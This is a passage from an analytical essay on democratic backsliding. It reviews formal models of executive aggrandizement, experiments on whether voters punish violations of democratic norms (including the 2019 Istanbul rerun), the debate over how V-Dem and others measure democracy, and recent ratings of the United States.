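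The model also lacks the kind of compounding that the drift argument needs. Authority only ever increases, but an executive who already has a lot of it needs less extra flexibility, so the court allows her a smaller further increase. If two executives face the same later emergencies, the one who starts with less authority can overtake the other.

Finally, in the version with two politicians, the incumbent's chance of staying in office is fixed and does not depend on her authority. An executive with complete authority can still lose the next election and leave, so the country remains a democracy in the minimal sense. The model leads to autocracy only if we also assume that executives use their new powers to tilt elections. That assumption is plausible, but neither the court's reasoning nor the proof depends on it.

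### Voters who trade liberty for security

Gratton and Lee (2022), in *Liberty, Security, and Accountability*, model voters who knowingly elect a government that breaks constitutional limits. In each period there may be a crisis that only such an "illiberal" government can handle. A liberal government gives voters liberty but leaves them unprotected in a crisis. Voters cannot observe a crisis directly, so they rely on an imperfect signal from the press and civil service. They see this signal unaltered under a liberal government, but an illiberal one can hide reassuring signals, which makes a crisis look more likely than it is.

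Voters know how much the government censors and take this into account. If the government reported a crisis every time, voters would learn nothing from its reports. It therefore hides reassuring signals only as often as it can while a crisis report still persuades voters to keep it in power. Censorship also hurts the government because voters who expect more of it have more reason to return to a liberal government, under which they can see the news for themselves.

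Grillo and colleagues describe three outcomes, for low, medium and high chances of a crisis. Gratton and Lee's result has four, because the middle case splits in two. The table gives the boundaries between them, assuming the value of liberty is half the harm from an unhandled crisis, the signal is right 75 percent of the time and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Chance of a crisis in each period | What voters do | Effect of censorship |
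|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | Always elect a liberal government | None |
| 25% to 61% | Alternate between liberal and illiberal governments | Illiberal governments last longer |
| 61% to 75% | Elect an illiberal government after a crisis signal and never remove it | Voters would otherwise alternate |
| Above 75% | Always elect an illiberal government | None |

If the chance of a crisis is 40 percent, fully informed voters would re-elect an illiberal government 45 percent of the time. The government can raise this to 60 percent by hiding about a quarter of the reassuring signals, which lengthens its average stay in office from 1.8 periods to 2.5. If the chance of a crisis is 65 percent, the government can hide every signal. Voters then have only the general likelihood of a crisis to go on, which is high enough that they keep the government in office forever. If they had seen the signals, they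 would have returned to a liberal government in about 43 percent of periods.

This gives a reason for illiberal rule to last, but the government's advantage does not grow, because it can censor as effectively in its first term as in its tenth. When voters remove it, they get the full signal back at once. In the basic model, a long spell of illiberal rule is therefore no harder to end than a short one.

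Gratton and Lee find some support for the starting assumption in World Values Survey data from 2010 to 2014. In fully consolidated democracies, people who feared terrorism or unemployment put less weight on civil rights and were more favourable to a strong leader who could ignore parliament and elections. They were not clearly less favourable to democracy in general. In a wider set of democracies, fear was associated with support for a strong leader only where constraints on the executive were strongest, as the model predicts. Gratton and Lee don't claim that fear causes these attitudes, and the survey cannot show whether censorship keeps illiberal governments in office.

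### How autocracy enters the model

Gratton and Lee add autocracy in an extension of their model. In each period, an illiberal government has a fixed chance of being able to abolish elections, and it always does so when it can. Autocracy is then permanent. If the chance is 5 percent per period, about 64 percent of countries will be autocracies after 20 periods of illiberal rule. In the long run, every country either remains a stable liberal democracy or becomes an autocracy. This result follows from the assumption that countries can enter autocracy but cannot leave it, so it isn't evidence that democracies drift toward autocracy. Any fixed chance above zero would give the same long-run result at a different speed.

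In the extension, strong checks and balances lower the chance that an illiberal government can abolish elections. Voters know this and become more willing to elect such a government, so autocratization is slower but may be more likely. Weak checks have the opposite effect, because voters who fear that elections will be abolished may put up with insecurity under a liberal government. This depends on voters judging the risk correctly. If they underestimate it, weak checks make takeover easier without making voters more careful.

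Gratton and Lee also discuss lasting damage to the press and civil service. If an illiberal government makes voters' information permanently less accurate, voters have more reason to avoid electing one. But once they have elected one, they gain less by removing it, because a liberal government can no longer give them reliable information. An illiberal spell then makes a return to liberal government less likely, which is closer to the compounding in the drift argument. Gratton and Lee again assume that the damage is permanent, though newspapers and statistical offices may recover.

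### Why voters miss or reward early steps

*The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2021) studies sixteen cases of backsliding, including the United States, and argues that incremental abuses of power divide and disorient the opposition. One reason may be that a step has an innocent explanation. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg in which an incumbent proposes an institutional reform and voters don't know his motives. He may be an "ideologue", who wants the reform only to pass his policies, or a "closet autocrat", who also wants power for its own sake. Voters may want the policy but dislike giving institutional power to a closet autocrat.

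Suppose the voters' ideal policy change is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the payoffs that Grillo and colleagues give, voters accept a reform of up to 0.55 if they think there is a 10 percent chance that the incumbent is a closet autocrat. If they think the chance is 50 percent, they accept a reform of up to 0.40. Both kinds of incumbent can propose the largest reform that voters will accept, so voters cannot tell from the proposal whether the incumbent is a closet autocrat. Voters may be right to accept the reform given what they know and still regret it later.

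Voters may even reward a first step toward autocracy. In *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, Grillo and Prato assume that people judge a government partly against what they expected of it. When an incumbent challenges a democratic norm, voters expect something bad, and they are relieved if he then retreats partway. Suppose voters lose 5 if he escalates fully and 1 if he retreats partway, and after the challenge they think both equally likely. They expect to lose 3, so a partial retreat leaves them 2 better off than they expected. If that relief counts as much as the outcome itself, the retreat is worth −1 + 2 = +1 to them, compared with 0 if he had never challenged the norm.

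Grillo and Prato cite the Italian party leader Matteo Salvini, who challenged President Sergio Mattarella in 2018 over the choice of finance minister. The post eventually went to a less controversial candidate. Salvini's approval rating rose by 9 points during the clash, and support for his party nearly doubled in just over a year. The mechanism would explain these gains, but so would voters' agreement with his policies.

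This model gives little support to the idea that one step leads to the next. Full escalation disappoints voters who had hoped for a retreat, and with the numbers above it is worth −5 − 2 = −7 to them. An incumbent who cares about popularity therefore has a reason to start a challenge but a stronger reason not to finish it. Grillo and Prato also find that mass polarization can make challenges rarer but more severe on average, because voters' support then depends less on what the incumbent does.

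People may also be better at noticing a sequence of steps than these models imply. *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding* (Yeung 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 4,234 participants in which officials violated democratic rules one step at a time. A majority of American respondents were willing to vote the incumbent out as the violations unfolded. However, respondents risk nothing by answering a survey, and they don't face an election tilted in the incumbent's favor.

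### What changes if successors can undo the steps

The court model is the closest to version 1 of the drift argument, in which every deviation grows. Authority rises from almost nothing, and the court doesn't regularly push it back at any level. But the court's allowances shrink as authority grows, while decline in version 1 speeds up at first.

Even small reversals change the outcome. Suppose that in each term the executive gains a tenth of the authority she still lacks, and courts withdraw 5 percent of what she already has. Her authority then settles at two thirds of complete authority, or at half if courts withdraw 10 percent. This calculation ignores how both sides would adjust their behaviour, but it shows that the drift to complete authority depends on the assumption that nobody can take any of it back.

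Luo and Przeworski's model fits version 1 only for some leaders. Tilt keeps growing if the incumbent is very popular or very unpopular, but voters can hold back an incumbent whose popularity is in between. As leaders change over time, the same country could be safe under one and at risk under another. This element of chance brings the model closer to version 3, in which shocks eventually push a democracy too far.

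Even if successors remove all the tilt they inherit, the unpopular incumbent who takes one random step before each election still has a 37 percent chance of never losing. If a country elects three such incumbents, each starting from zero tilt, the chance that at least one never loses is about 75 percent. Successors can't remove the tilt while an incumbent who survived the early elections stays in office. It might disappear when he dies or retires, but it can outlast him if his party inherits it.

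Gratton and Lee's model belongs with version 3, because crises arrive by chance and lead voters to choose illiberal governments. The basic model already lets successors repair the damage, since the signal returns in full as soon as a liberal government takes office. Some countries therefore alternate between liberal and illiberal governments instead of sliding toward autocracy. But no successor can repair the damage in the range where voters never remove an illiberal government. The extension treats autocracy as permanent. If autocracies sometimes ended, their long-run share would depend on how often they ended compared with how often democracies fell, and the model doesn't specify how often autocracies end.

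Version 2 gets the least support from these models. It requires a threshold in the level of democracy, but the thresholds in these models are in the popularity of politicians and the frequency of crises. Both can change while a country's level of democracy stays the same, so a country could cross from safety into decline because it elected a different leader or entered a decade with more frequent crises.

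## Checking whether citizens punish small violations

Courts, soldiers and rival parties can resist a government that breaks the rules, but in most of the models above, voters ultimately decide whether it stays in power. A government that tilts elections can still lose one if enough of its own supporters desert it, so premise 3 of the drift argument depends heavily on how many do. Researchers have measured this in survey experiments and in a few real elections where voters learned of a violation at a known time.

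### Why voters tolerate manipulation by their own side

Voters can value democracy and still re-elect a government that subverts it. *When Polarization Trumps Civic Virtue* (Svolik 2017, final version 2020) explains this by noting that voters can punish the incumbent only by backing the challenger, whose policies many voters in a polarized society strongly dislike. These voters see the manipulation and dislike it for its own sake, but put up with it to get the policies they want. In some of the models above, by contrast, voters were deceived or relieved.

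In Grillo and colleagues' model, an incumbent who manipulates the election gains votes among uninformed voters, who have no policy preferences, and loses votes among informed ones. If enough informed voters hold extreme views, he manipulates the election and also proposes more extreme policies.

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America*, use a version in which the loss is easy to calculate. A candidate costs a voter α times the squared distance between their policies, plus δ if the candidate violates democratic principles. Let d be the distance between the two candidates' policies. If the right-wing candidate commits a violation, the voter who is indifferent between the two moves to the right of the midpoint by

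δ / (2αd).

Suppose the candidates stand at −0.5 and +0.5, with α = 1 and δ = 0.4. The point at which a voter is indifferent then shifts from 0 to 0.2. A voter at 0.1 prefers the right-wing candidate's policies by 0.2, which is less than 0.4, so she defects. A voter at 0.3 prefers them by 0.6 and stays. If the candidates move to −1 and +1, only voters between 0 and 0.1 defect, even though voters care about democracy as much as before.

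The number of votes a candidate loses this way depends on how many voters are near the middle. If voters are spread evenly from −1 to 1, 10 percent of them lie between 0 and 0.2, and a candidate who started at 50 percent falls to 40. If most voters cluster at the two ends and only 4 percent lie in that range, he falls to 46. If the manipulation also adds 6 percentage points to his share, he loses with 46 percent when voters are evenly spread and wins with 52 percent when they are clustered at the ends.

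Polarization here means distance between policies. Other researchers study affective polarization, which is hostility toward the other party and its supporters, so evidence for Svolik's mechanism shouldn't be read as evidence that partisan hostility explains backsliding. Druckman, in *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America*, argues for looking at a wider range of causes among elites and citizens.

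### The American experiment

Graham and Svolik tested the model on 1,691 Americans in August and September 2018. Each respondent chose 16 times between two invented candidates for a state legislature. The candidates' party, age, sex, race, profession, experience and positions on two policies varied at random. In some pairs, one candidate also held an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that favour the other party, ignoring rulings by judges that party appointed, or prosecuting journalists who accuse the governor of misconduct without naming their sources. The opponent's profile listed something neutral instead, such as service on a committee that sets the legislature's schedule.

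Because positions were assigned to candidates at random, the difference in votes measures the effect of the position. An undemocratic position reduced a candidate's vote share by 11.7 percentage points on average, from 50.0 to 38.3 percent. Support for prosecuting journalists reduced it the most, by about 16 points, and support for banning certain protests the least, by about 10. Respondents punished extramarital affairs and tax offences more severely than any of these positions.

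Candidates who broke a democratic principle lost a larger share of their supporters from the other party than of those from their own. In contests between a Democrat and a Republican, 63.1 percent of respondents backed their own party's candidate if neither candidate broke a democratic principle, and 54.8 percent did if their own party's candidate broke one. The candidate therefore lost about 13 percent of supporters from his own party, compared with about 34 percent of those who had crossed party lines to support him. Graham and Svolik estimate that voters are roughly half as strict with their own party as with the other.

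In a primary, a voter can reject one Republican for another without helping the Democrats. Respondents punished violations slightly more in such contests (13.3 points, against 10.4 in contests between parties). But Democrats would punish a Republican most severely, and most states don't let them vote in a Republican primary.

The average of 11.7 points is too high for most real elections, because random assignment produced many kinds of candidate that are rare in practice, such as Republicans with left-wing policies. Graham and Svolik therefore narrowed the comparison in stages. The loss was 10.4 points in contests between the parties, 7.3 when the candidates also had different policies, and 3.5 when the Republican stood to the right of the Democrat on both economic and social policy.

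A loss of 3.5 points reverses a lead of about 7. Only 5.1 percent of US House districts had a margin that small in 2016, and 15.2 percent in 2018. But few of the choices met all the conditions, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from a gain of 2.6 points to a loss of 9.5. A loss of 9.5 points could reverse a lead of 19, which would put many more districts at risk. This experiment is often cited as showing that "only 3.5 percent of Americans punish violations," but that figure is more precise than the data allow.

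Graham and Svolik also studied a real case. On the eve of Montana's special House election in May 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Officials already held more than 90 percent of the absentee ballots, so the people who had cast them couldn't react. Graham and Svolik compared how absentee and election-day voters in 87 precincts had each shifted since 2016. The assault lowered Gianforte's support among election-day voters by 3.6 points, and the drop was largest in politically moderate precincts.

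He won by 50.2 percent to 44.1. If absentee voters, who cast about 70 percent of Montana's ballots, had turned against him to the same degree, he would still have won, with about 51 percent of the two-party vote. But assaulting a reporter doesn't change any rule, and some voters may have punished him for the violence without thinking about press freedom.

### Istanbul votes twice

On 31 March 2019, Ekrem İmamoğlu of the opposition CHP won the race for mayor of Istanbul, beating the candidate of Turkey's governing party, the AKP, by 13,729 votes. The AKP alleged irregularities, and on 6 May the electoral commission voted seven to four to annul the result on the ground that some ballot-box officials were not civil servants. The same officials had overseen other races that day, in which the AKP did better, and the commission let those results stand. The same two candidates ran again on 23 June,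 and İmamoğlu won by 806,014 votes.

In *Voting Against Autocracy*, Svolik (2023) asks which voters produced the difference. Election returns alone can't show this, because different shifts among voters can produce the same totals. He combines the returns with surveys of 6,247 people, taken before the rerun, and matches the answers to the results at about 31,000 ballot boxes. He counts invalid ballots and votes for small parties as abstentions. The last two columns below follow from his estimates.

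| Movement between March and June | Voters who moved against the AKP | Voters who moved the other way | Net movement | Effect on İmamoğlu's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the AKP and the CHP | 298,000 | 88,000 | 210,000 | 420,000 |
| Between abstention and the CHP | 399,000 | 38,000 | 361,000 | 361,000 |
| Between the AKP and abstention | 220,000 | 210,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Each voter who switched sides changed the lead by two votes, because one side lost a vote and the other gained it. Switching therefore produced a little over half of the change in the lead, although fewer people switched than went from abstaining to voting for İmamoğlu. About 88 percent of the electorate did the same thing both times.

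Abstention as Svolik defines it fell by 3.3 percent of registered voters, but official turnout rose by only about half a percentage point. Most of the net gain he attributes to mobilization must therefore have come from people who had voted for a small party or spoiled their ballot in March. The rerun is better evidence that opposition voters can unite behind one candidate than that a violation brings large numbers of non-voters to the polls.

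Something else might have changed between March and June. Press coverage mentioned Turkey's 2018 currency crisis, and the close first result may have persuaded more people that their vote mattered. Svolik calculates that an economic cause would need to have the same effect as unemployment rising 4.6 percent within three months, which had not happened in the AKP's 17 years in power. He can't rule out every alternative, but any other cause would have to appear only in Istanbul, only in those weeks, and help only the opposition's candidate for mayor.

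*Partisanship Versus Democracy* offers a more sceptical reading. Even after the annulment, 45 percent of voters chose the AKP's candidate, and polls suggested that only 1 to 2 percent of the electorate had switched to İmamoğlu. Svolik's estimate of 298,000 switchers is not far from this, at nearly 3 percent of the electorate and about 7 percent of the AKP's March voters. The disagreement is mostly about what to expect of voters. A shift that small turned a near tie into a landslide, but it would not have removed a mayor who had won by 20 points.

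### Why surveys and elections disagree

Svolik also ran a candidate-choice experiment in Turkey just after the rerun. When an AKP candidate proposed firing government employees who had not voted for the party, his share of the two-party vote fell from 55 percent to 32. In the Istanbul rerun, the AKP's share fell from 49.9 percent to 45.4. Svolik describes the punishment in the experiment as about twice as large as in the election, but the drop in vote share was about five times as large (23 points compared with 4.5).

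Several things could explain the gap. The experiment described each candidate by just two political facts, so the violation stood out. It also left out President Erdoğan, and some voters may find it easier to abandon an unknown AKP politician than to defy him. Respondents' answers had no consequences for them. The samples also differed, because the experiment covered the whole country.

The two also differ on how people punish. In the experiment, about half of those who left the AKP said they would stay at home. In Istanbul, the AKP replaced nearly all the supporters who stayed at home with new voters. A survey experiment cannot capture this replacement because no party is campaigning.

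These differences all suggest that experiments overstate how much voters punish violations. The Istanbul case may overstate it too. Svolik suggests it could be close to an upper bound, because the violation was blatant and voters could respond within weeks. He leaves open whether voters would punish more or less in national elections, because these raise the stakes on both sides.

Experiments by other researchers also find a double standard. In one that Topaz summarizes, people were more willing to support policies that erode democratic norms if their own party held power. The gap more than doubled among people the researchers had first asked to list ways the other party threatened them. Topaz also cites evidence that voters penalize several specific violations across party lines, and that the parties divide most sharply over voter-identification laws. A single figure for how much voters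 punish violations hides this variation, and a government can choose the violations its supporters mind least.

### Stated support is a poor guide

More than 85 percent of Americans agree that democracy is better than any other form of government. Turks rate the importance of living in a democracy at 8.6 out of 10 on average, and AKP voters rate it only slightly lower than CHP voters do. These figures don't measure how many people would punish a violation, because respondents aren't asked to give anything up. In Democracy Paradox's interview *Milan Svolik Asks* (2026), Svolik says researchers are "badly mismeasuring" how much people care about democracy.

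People also fail to punish violations that they recognize. Respondents in both countries rated the practices in the experiments as undemocratic before they saw any candidates. In Istanbul, 27 percent of those who had voted for the AKP in March reacted negatively to the annulment. But only about 7 percent switched to İmamoğlu in June, and another 5 percent stayed at home or chose a small party, which some of them would have done anyway. So more than half of the AKP voters who disapproved of the annulment must have voted for the party again.

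A reader can spot the error in someone else's argument by checking what respondents would have had to give up to punish a violation. They give up nothing when they answer a question about democracy in general, and little when they choose between two candidates of the same party. A choice between their own party and its main rival tests the sacrifice that matters in most elections.

### Forces that work over decades

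Public opinion might still slowly counteract democratic decline where elections do not. *In the Mood for Democracy?* (Claassen 2020) combined many surveys into yearly estimates of public support for democracy in 135 countries, for up to 30 years. Support tended to fall after a country became more democratic and rise after it became less so. This would be a restoring force, much like the thermostat that Wiesner and colleagues describe. Support responded to changes in the liberal side of democracy, such as limits on what a majority may do, but not to changes in elections themselves.

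Tai, Hu and Solt, in *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty*, object that Claassen's analysis treated his yearly scores, which are uncertain estimates, as exact. When they allowed for that uncertainty, they no longer found good evidence that support rises after democracy declines. Even if it does rise, the scores measure stated support, which voters may not act on.

A second slow force would strengthen democracy. Persson and Tabellini (2009), in *Democratic Capital*, propose that experience of democracy builds up a stock of "democratic capital" that protects it. They measure this capital by a country's democratic history and by how democratic its neighbours are, and test the idea on about 150 countries over 150 years. Countries with more democratic capital were less likely to leave democracy and more likely to leave autocracy.

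Suppose that a country's stock of democratic capital starts at zero, that each democratic year closes 2 percent of the gap between the stock and its maximum, and that each autocratic year removes 2 percent of the stock. After 50 years of democracy the stock is at 64 percent of its maximum, and after 20 further years of autocracy it falls to 42 percent. A short autocracy would leave much of the protection intact, while a long one would use it up. Democratic capital therefore compounds too, which makes democracies safer as they age and autocracies harder to end the longer they last.

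The main objection is that old democracies may have been sturdier from the start. If half of new democracies have a 5 percent risk of collapse each year, the other half have a 0.5 percent risk, and neither risk ever changes, the average starts at 2.75 percent. After 50 years most of the fragile ones have collapsed, and the average among the survivors is 0.9 percent. Experience appears to protect democracy even though no country has become safer. The influence of neighbours is similarly hard to isolate, because they often share the same trade, allies and history.

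In *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support*, first circulated in 2021, Acemoglu, Ajzenman, Aksoy and colleagues look for the mechanism in individuals, using surveys from more than 110 countries to compare generations within the same country. People who had lived under democracy for longer supported it more, but almost all of the effect came from democracies that delivered growth, peace and public services. The researchers found a similar pattern when they compared immigrants by how much democracy they had experienced before moving. This helps answer the objection that conditions in the country where people now live explain the result, although people who emigrate may differ from those who stay.

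This conflicts with Claassen, who found little sign that time under democracy builds support. Both could be right, since he follows national averages from year to year and Acemoglu and colleagues compare generations. But the increase in support they find depends on how well democracy performs, so a country in a long slump may not get it. They also measure stated support, and the experiments give little reason to think that people who express more support for democracy will stop voting for their own party if it packs a court.

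### Whether the punishment is large enough

The evidence from voters suggests that in realistic contests, a government loses a few percentage points of the vote for a small violation. That is enough to unseat a government nearly tied with its rival, and possibly enough to deter one that expects a close race. But a government with 58 percent of the vote can lose 4 points and keep its majority.

Whether punishment by voters stops the drift over several elections depends on whether the voters who desert the government come back. Suppose a government starts with 55 percent of the vote, and each term it commits a new violation that gives it a lasting advantage of 2 points but drives away 3.5 points of its support. If the deserters never return, its share falls to 53.5, 52, 50.5 and then 49 percent, and it loses the fourth election. If they return after one election, so that only the latest violation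 counts against it, its share is 53.5 percent in the first election and then rises to 55.5, 57.5 and 59.5 percent. Neither the experiments nor the Istanbul rerun measured how long voters stay away.

Svolik's Turkish data suggest one way punishment could weaken over time. A party that has already lost its most principled supporters has fewer left who would abandon it over a violation. In his experiment, educated voters, who might be expected to care most about democracy, had little effect on the AKP's vote because few of them supported the party by 2019. The defections that reduced its vote most came from voters who had less education and were often religious. These results show that after almost two decades the AKP still had some supporters who would punish it.

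To punish a government at the polls, citizens also need an honest count. Svolik contrasts Turkey, where the government manipulated the campaign but generally not the count, with Russia, where it manipulated both. Erdoğan conceded on the night of the rerun. If a government falsifies the results, a landslide against it does not remove it, and citizens have to fight or protest instead. The start of systematic election-day fraud is therefore a plausible threshold for version 2 of the drift argument, and an analyst can define it before looking at what happened next.

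Voters in Istanbul forced the government to accept defeat in an honest count, but the government kept the means of choosing its next opponent. Prosecutors charged İmamoğlu with insulting officials after he called those who had cancelled the first election fools, and a court convicted him in 2022. In March 2025, when he was the opposition's leading contender for the presidency, a court jailed him pending trial on corruption charges.

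## Choosing a measure of democracy

Any claim that democracies drift toward autocracy depends on how democracy is measured. In Istanbul, for example, the opposition won an honestly counted election, and a court later jailed the winner. Someone who judges a country by whether governments lose elections would rate Turkey higher than someone who judges it by how the government treats its opponents. An analyst also has to choose between sorting countries into categories and scoring them on a scale, between counting countries and counting people, and between expert ratings and facts that anyone can check.

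### Categories and scales

A yes-or-no classification suits the minimal definition and makes it easy to count how often democracy falls and returns, but the line between democracy and dictatorship is hard to draw. Botswana's governing party held power for nearly six decades until it lost the 2024 election. Before that loss, the strict rule that Przeworski once used would have counted Botswana as a dictatorship. After the party lost and left office, the same rule would reclassify its earlier decades in power as democratic. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's yearly survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), relies on ratings that had classed Botswana as a democracy for over 50 years.

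V-Dem sorts countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. At the end of 2025 it counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies. But 13 of those democracies and 8 of those autocracies are borderline cases that could belong in the other group, so the number of democracies could be from 74 to 95. The top of that range equals V-Dem's best estimate for 2016, the peak year, so the count alone is weak evidence of decline.

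A scale needs no cutoff between democracy and autocracy, and it registers partial declines, the subject of versions 1 and 2 of the drift argument. But its scores depend on what it includes. V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index covers elections and the freedoms they depend on. Its Liberal Democracy Index adds civil liberties and the limits that courts and legislatures place on the executive. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index also covers political participation and political culture (Pew Research Center, 2026). A country could lose points for its political culture even though its governments can lose elections as easily as before.

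### How V-Dem turns ratings into a score

For questions that need judgement, such as how far a government censors the press, V-Dem aims to have at least five experts per country. Each expert picks a level for every year, usually from 0 to 4. Some experts are stricter than others, so V-Dem combines their ratings with a statistical model instead of simply averaging them. The model assumes that a country has a true level in each year, that each expert sees it with some error, and that experts differ in where they draw the line between one level and the next.

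V-Dem can estimate the cut-offs because some experts rate several countries and many rate the same short descriptions of invented countries. Suppose one expert gives a description a 3 and another gives it a 2. If the first also gives a real country a 3 and the second gives it a 2, they probably agree about that country, and the second is just stricter. An expert whose ratings often differ from everyone else's has less influence on the score.

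The model produces a range of plausible values. V-Dem publishes a central value as the score and the spread as an uncertainty interval, which is wide where experts are few or disagree. Nord and colleagues count the countries where some aspect of democracy has changed over ten years. They include a country only if its score changed by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the intervals at the start and end of the period don't overlap.

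The interval reflects disagreement between experts, not errors they share. The model treats each expert's strictness as constant over time. If all of them became stricter in the same year, the score would fall even if the country had not changed.

V-Dem then combines the indicators. If E is the Electoral Democracy Index and L is the liberal component, the Liberal Democracy Index is

0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L.

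For a country with E = 0.85 and L = 0.9, this comes to 0.77. If L drops to 0.7 and E stays the same, the index falls to 0.64. The index can therefore fall sharply without any change in how elections work.

### Countries or people

Nord and colleagues average the Liberal Democracy Index in several ways, and the world looks very different depending on the weights.

| Weighting | Peak | Fall from the peak by 2025 | When the world was last at the 2025 level |
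|---|---|---|---|
| Every country counts equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |
| By economic output | 0.60 in 2000 | Over 36% | More than 50 years ago |

They prefer to weight by population because democracy is rule by the people, and they don't think gains in small countries make up for losses in large ones. That makes sense for measuring how many people live under democracy. But the drift argument is about what happens to a country whatever its size, so the unweighted average tests it better.

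Weighting by population also lets one large country shift the world average. The United States, with about 4 percent of the world's people, lost 0.18 points on the index in 2025, which lowered the population-weighted average by about 0.008 and the unweighted average by 0.001. India has about 18 percent of the world's people, so a fall of 0.25 there would account for more than a third of the population-weighted decline since 2003.

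Borderline cases also matter more. V-Dem places 74 percent of humanity in autocracies, including Indonesia and Mexico, which are both close enough to the dividing line that they could be democracies. Counting both as democracies would cut the figure to about 69 percent.

### Experts or facts that anyone can count

Experts can take account of things that statistics miss, such as pressure on a judge or an editor, but a shared mood can also affect their ratings. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Little and Meng looked for evidence of a global decline in democracy using facts that need little judgement, such as how incumbents perform in elections, and found little sign of it over the past decade. Their other measures included violations of term limits and the number of journalists killed, which had barely changed in total, according to Democracy Digest's *Democratic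 backsliding is real, but hard to measure*.

Little and Meng consider two explanations for the gap. Experts may have become harsher, perhaps because they constantly hear media warnings about democracy. Or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that don't show up in the countable facts. Little and Meng can't rule out the second explanation, but they argue that existing evidence doesn't justify it.

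In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), V-Dem researchers reply by arguing that such facts cover too little of democracy and miss gradual erosion. In *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024), Gorokhovskaia replies for Freedom House, an American organisation that also rates countries. She disputes the suggestion that an American media echo chamber has swayed its analysts. V-Dem's raters are not mainly American, since 61 percent of them were born or live in the main country they rate. That makes a purely American bias less likely, but people in many countries could still share the same pessimism.

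Both sides could be partly right. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 countries hold a national election each year and governments lose 40 percent of them. If governments in a quarter of countries then tilt elections enough to cut their chance of losing to 30 percent, the global rate of defeat falls by 2.5 points. But chance alone gives the difference between one decade and the next a standard error of 2.8 points, so serious backsliding in a quarter of countries could go unnoticed. On the other hand, V-Dem's unweighted average has fallen by only 0.04 since 2012, and a small shift in the standards of all its experts would be enough to produce that.

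A small, uniform shift in experts' standards would not explain V-Dem's whole pattern, though. Between 2015 and 2025, freedom of expression fell substantially in 44 countries and rose substantially in 11. If experts had become a little harsher everywhere, we would expect small falls in most countries instead of large ones in some. Experts may still have become harsher mainly toward governments that get bad press.

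In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues try to combine the two kinds of evidence. They use observable facts to predict the scores in three well-known indices, then examine the trend in the predictions. They find backsliding, but it starts later and is weaker than some of the original indices suggest. The average level of democracy has stayed flat or declined modestly. Freedom House's scores fit the recent facts especially badly. This method can't detect erosion that doesn't show up in these facts, so it probably understates the decline if leaders now undermine democracy more subtly.

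The two sides now disagree less than it first appears. Little and Meng (2024), in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, write that all sides agree that at least some countries are backsliding. In March 2026, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, Coppedge, Gerring, Knutsen and Teorell, published a commentary in the Democracy Report. They defend the data but think the report overstates some of its conclusions, including the extent of the global decline. They object to its "inflated language", its neglect of uncertainty and its use of population weights, and they call the lines between its categories arbitrary. An unweighted fall of 10 percent is not far from the modest decline that Weitzel and colleagues allow for. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how to describe the decline.

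### The United States in the expert ratings

The choice of measure matters a great deal for the United States. According to Nord and colleagues, the country's score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, its largest one-year drop in data going back to 1789. Its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries, and V-Dem reclassified it from a liberal to an electoral democracy, a status it last had more than 50 years ago.

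| Component | Score in 2023 or 2024 | Score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Clean elections | Unchanged | Unchanged |

V-Dem's experts rate the quality of elections only in election years, so the 2025 score in the last row repeats their 2024 rating. It doesn't show that American elections withstood the first year of President Trump's second term, because the experts hadn't yet rated an election held during that term.

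*The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026), published in September by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation based in Stockholm, came to a similar conclusion. The organisation rates American democracy on 30 indicators, and nearly half were at their lowest since the data began in 1975, including judicial independence, press freedom and the effectiveness of the legislature. Common Dreams' *Report Finds Global Deterioration in Democracy* quotes a more careful comparison from the report, which finds seven statistically significant declines between 2020 and 2025 and no advances. Business Today's *Trump undermining rule of law?* notes that International IDEA had already listed the United States as backsliding in 2021.

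This confirmation is weaker than it looks, because International IDEA builds many of its indicators partly from V-Dem's ratings. Little and Meng's worry is also quite relevant here, since few governments receive as much hostile commentary from academics as this one. Experts also disagree about how to classify the American regime. The political scientist Steven Levitsky has called it a kind of authoritarianism, while V-Dem still classifies it as a democracy.

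### Court rulings and the midterm elections

Compliance with courts seems easy to observe, since a government either obeys an order or doesn't. V-Dem's two indicators of compliance both fell in 2025, but these are also expert ratings, so they can't serve as a check on the experts. Nord and colleagues also report that the administration refused to follow some orders. To know how serious this is, we would need the share of orders it obeyed, which a list of refusals doesn't provide. Nord and colleagues cite a tracker with over 600 lawsuits against the administration, which offers plenty of material for such a count.

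Even a count would involve some judgement. When the Supreme Court ruled against some of Trump's tariffs in early 2026, he insulted the justices and imposed a new 10 percent tariff under a different law. Nord and colleagues regard this response as a way of getting around the court. A strict count would record it as compliance, because the ruling did not forbid tariffs under other laws. When four federal judges struck down his orders punishing law firms for representing his opponents, the Justice Department appealed, as any losing party may.

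The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave a clearer result. Before the vote, the Justice Department sued 24 states for refusing to hand over election records and voter lists. Trump also ordered new rules on proof of citizenship and postal voting without Congress, though courts blocked many of them. In the V-Dem Institute's *Democratic Backsliding Reaches Western Democracies* (2026), Staffan Lindberg, who leads the team behind V-Dem's report, called the midterms a "critical test".

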